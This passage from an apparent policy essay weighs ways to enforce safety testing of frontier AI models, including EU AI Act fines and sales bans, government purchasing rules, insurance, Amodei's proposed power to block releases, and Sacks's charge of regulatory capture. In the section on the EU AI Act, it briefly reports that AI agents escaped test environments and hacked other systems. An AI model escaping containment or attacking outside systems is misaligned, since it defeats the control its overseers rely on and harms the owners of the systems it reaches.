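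The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $50 billion in sales, that is $1.5 billion, five times what DARPA will pay a company in Stage C. The Commission can also impose the fine on a company that refuses access, so a company can't avoid the risk of a fine by keeping the testers out.

The Commission's power to restrict sales probably matters more than the fine. A company expecting to earn $5 billion a year from a new model might accept a $1.5 billion penalty, but a sales ban would end its revenue from European customers. This gives the Commission some of the power that the Pentagon has over a weapons contractor, even though the Commission doesn't have to buy anything.

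The EU AI Act is weakest before a model goes on the market, because it generally exempts research, testing and development at that stage. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Reuters reported on December 4, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The exemption could soon matter in these cases, since some lawyers argue that it protects such tests. If they are right, Europe can punish a company for selling a dangerous model but not for an accident while testing one, even if the victim is European.

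A company can also keep its best model out of Europe. That would protect Europeans from some misuse by local customers, but a model used only in an American laboratory could still attack a computer in Paris. Europe's threat works as long as the company wants European customers more than it wants to avoid the test. The US government may side with the company, since CAISI's mission includes defending American companies against burdensome foreign rules.

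### Buyers and insurers

A government can set conditions on what it buys without a new law. Companies that want to sell cloud computing to American agencies, for example, must have their security assessed under a program called FedRAMP. Agencies could similarly refuse to buy an AI model that hasn't had a recent outside test. The Pentagon would be an obvious place to start, because in May 2026 it announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

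A purchasing rule affects only sales to the buyer that sets it. If the government accounts for $100 million of a company's $50 billion in sales, refusing to buy puts 0.2% of those sales at risk. The rule could have more effect if banks, hospitals and state governments adopted the same test, because together they buy far more. They would also have a selfish reason to enforce it, since they suffer when a model leaks their data or gives a patient bad advice. They have much less reason to care whether a model could help a stranger build a weapon, so purchasing rules are likely to be stricter about reliability than about dangers to everyone else.

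Insurers can also make testing worthwhile. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured because it would have to pay if they exploded. Suppose an AI company wants $1 billion of cover, and an insurer puts the yearly chance of a full claim at 2% for an untested model and 1% for a tested one. If premiums covered only expected claims, passing the test would save the company $10 million a year. That is many times the $300,000 to $600,000 that Brundage and colleagues estimate for a basic audit.

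Insurance works less well for the worst dangers. Boilers explode one at a time, so the premiums from thousands of safe boilers cover the damage from a few bad ones. A flaw in a popular AI model could harm thousands of customers on the same day, and an insurer that covered all of them might go bankrupt. Insurers would have to cap their payments, so premiums would not reflect harm above the cap. A company also needs insurance only if it expects to be liable for the harm, or if a law, lender or customer requires it. A company worth more than a trillion dollars can pay for most accidents itself.

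### Amodei's case for a power to block

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law that would stop a dangerous model before anyone sells it. He proposed five principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026): risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and control of the industry's overall pace. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes the details. Government agencies, or outside testers they license, would examine every frontier model for risks from biology, cyberattacks, loss of control and other threats to national security. Companies would have to give embedded evaluators "roughly employee-like access" to their safety work.

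The government could then block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for these decisions so that officials can't make them secretly or arbitrarily. Such a process might have given Anthropic the written explanation it lacked in the dispute over Fable 5.

Amodei also proposes a waiting period before a much stronger model may help improve its successors. It might last 60 to 90 days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) that Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait, which could grow. The company has also delayed training its next model from November to January. Amodei opposes a complete pause because he thinks authoritarian states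 would not join it and the world would lose the benefits of AI.

His best argument for compulsion is that a single careless company can cause a disaster. If each of the six companies in the Accord independently has a 90% chance of keeping its promises, the chance that all six keep them is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. A company that waits 90 days also risks losing customers to one that doesn't, so even a company that thinks the wait is wise may hesitate to go first. This may explain why Anthropic is waiting only 14 days while asking for a law that requires a much longer wait, though a critic could answer that the company is unwilling to lose customers for its principles.

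The proposal leaves open what happens when a test is inconclusive, which may be the most common result. For example, testers might find no way around a model's safeguards but suspect they would with another month. The company could launch if the government had to prove that the risk was unacceptable, but would have to wait if the company had to show that the risk was acceptable. American law doesn't allow full production of major weapons until they have been tested. Legislators would have to decide who bears the burden of proof for AI, and a power to block releases would mean much less if companies could always launch when results were inconclusive.

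### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules in its own favor. Leading companies can afford to comply with rules that would ruin smaller competitors. Suppose compliance costs every developer $5 million a year. That is 0.01% of sales for a company with $50 billion in annual sales, but 25% for a startup with $20 million. If the startup also needs cash to survive a 90-day wait, it may never get to compete.

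In October, Sacks objected more specifically to an earlier bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would have classed any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as frontier. He accepted that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He is right about the threshold. If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $20 million today will cost $2.5 million in six years, and the rule will cover companies nowhere near the frontier. The EU uses the same number as a first guide to which models need extra scrutiny, though the Commission can adjust it.

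Critics of the industry share some of Sacks's suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he points out that Anthropic is winning the race and objects to giving its chief executive so much say over the rules. Limits on the whole industry's pace would especially help the leading company. Investors didn't seem to fear the plan. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, noted that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei published it. However, one day's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have been reacting to something else.

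Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Their agreement does not settle why they want limits. They may all be frightened by what they are building, but as leading companies they would also all gain from rules that kept out another competitor.

Sacks's argument is much weaker against testing itself. Whether a model can break into a bank does not depend on who proposed the test, and a company with the strongest models would be among the first to have a model blocked. A law could also answer much of his objection by covering only models close to the current best, as Brundage and colleagues do in their definition of the frontier, and by having the government pay for small developers' tests. DARPA similarly pays for Stage A, so a quantum startup doesn't need to be rich to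 have its design examined. The rules on the industry's pace would still be harder to defend, because they protect a leader's position even if every company passes its tests.

Congress may consider such a law in 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that the Democrats will try to regulate AI and that the administration will veto whatever they pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, which would require many Republican votes. If he is right, an American company that ignores a failed safety test in 2027 will face no set penalty at home, but it may still be subjected to an export control without warning.
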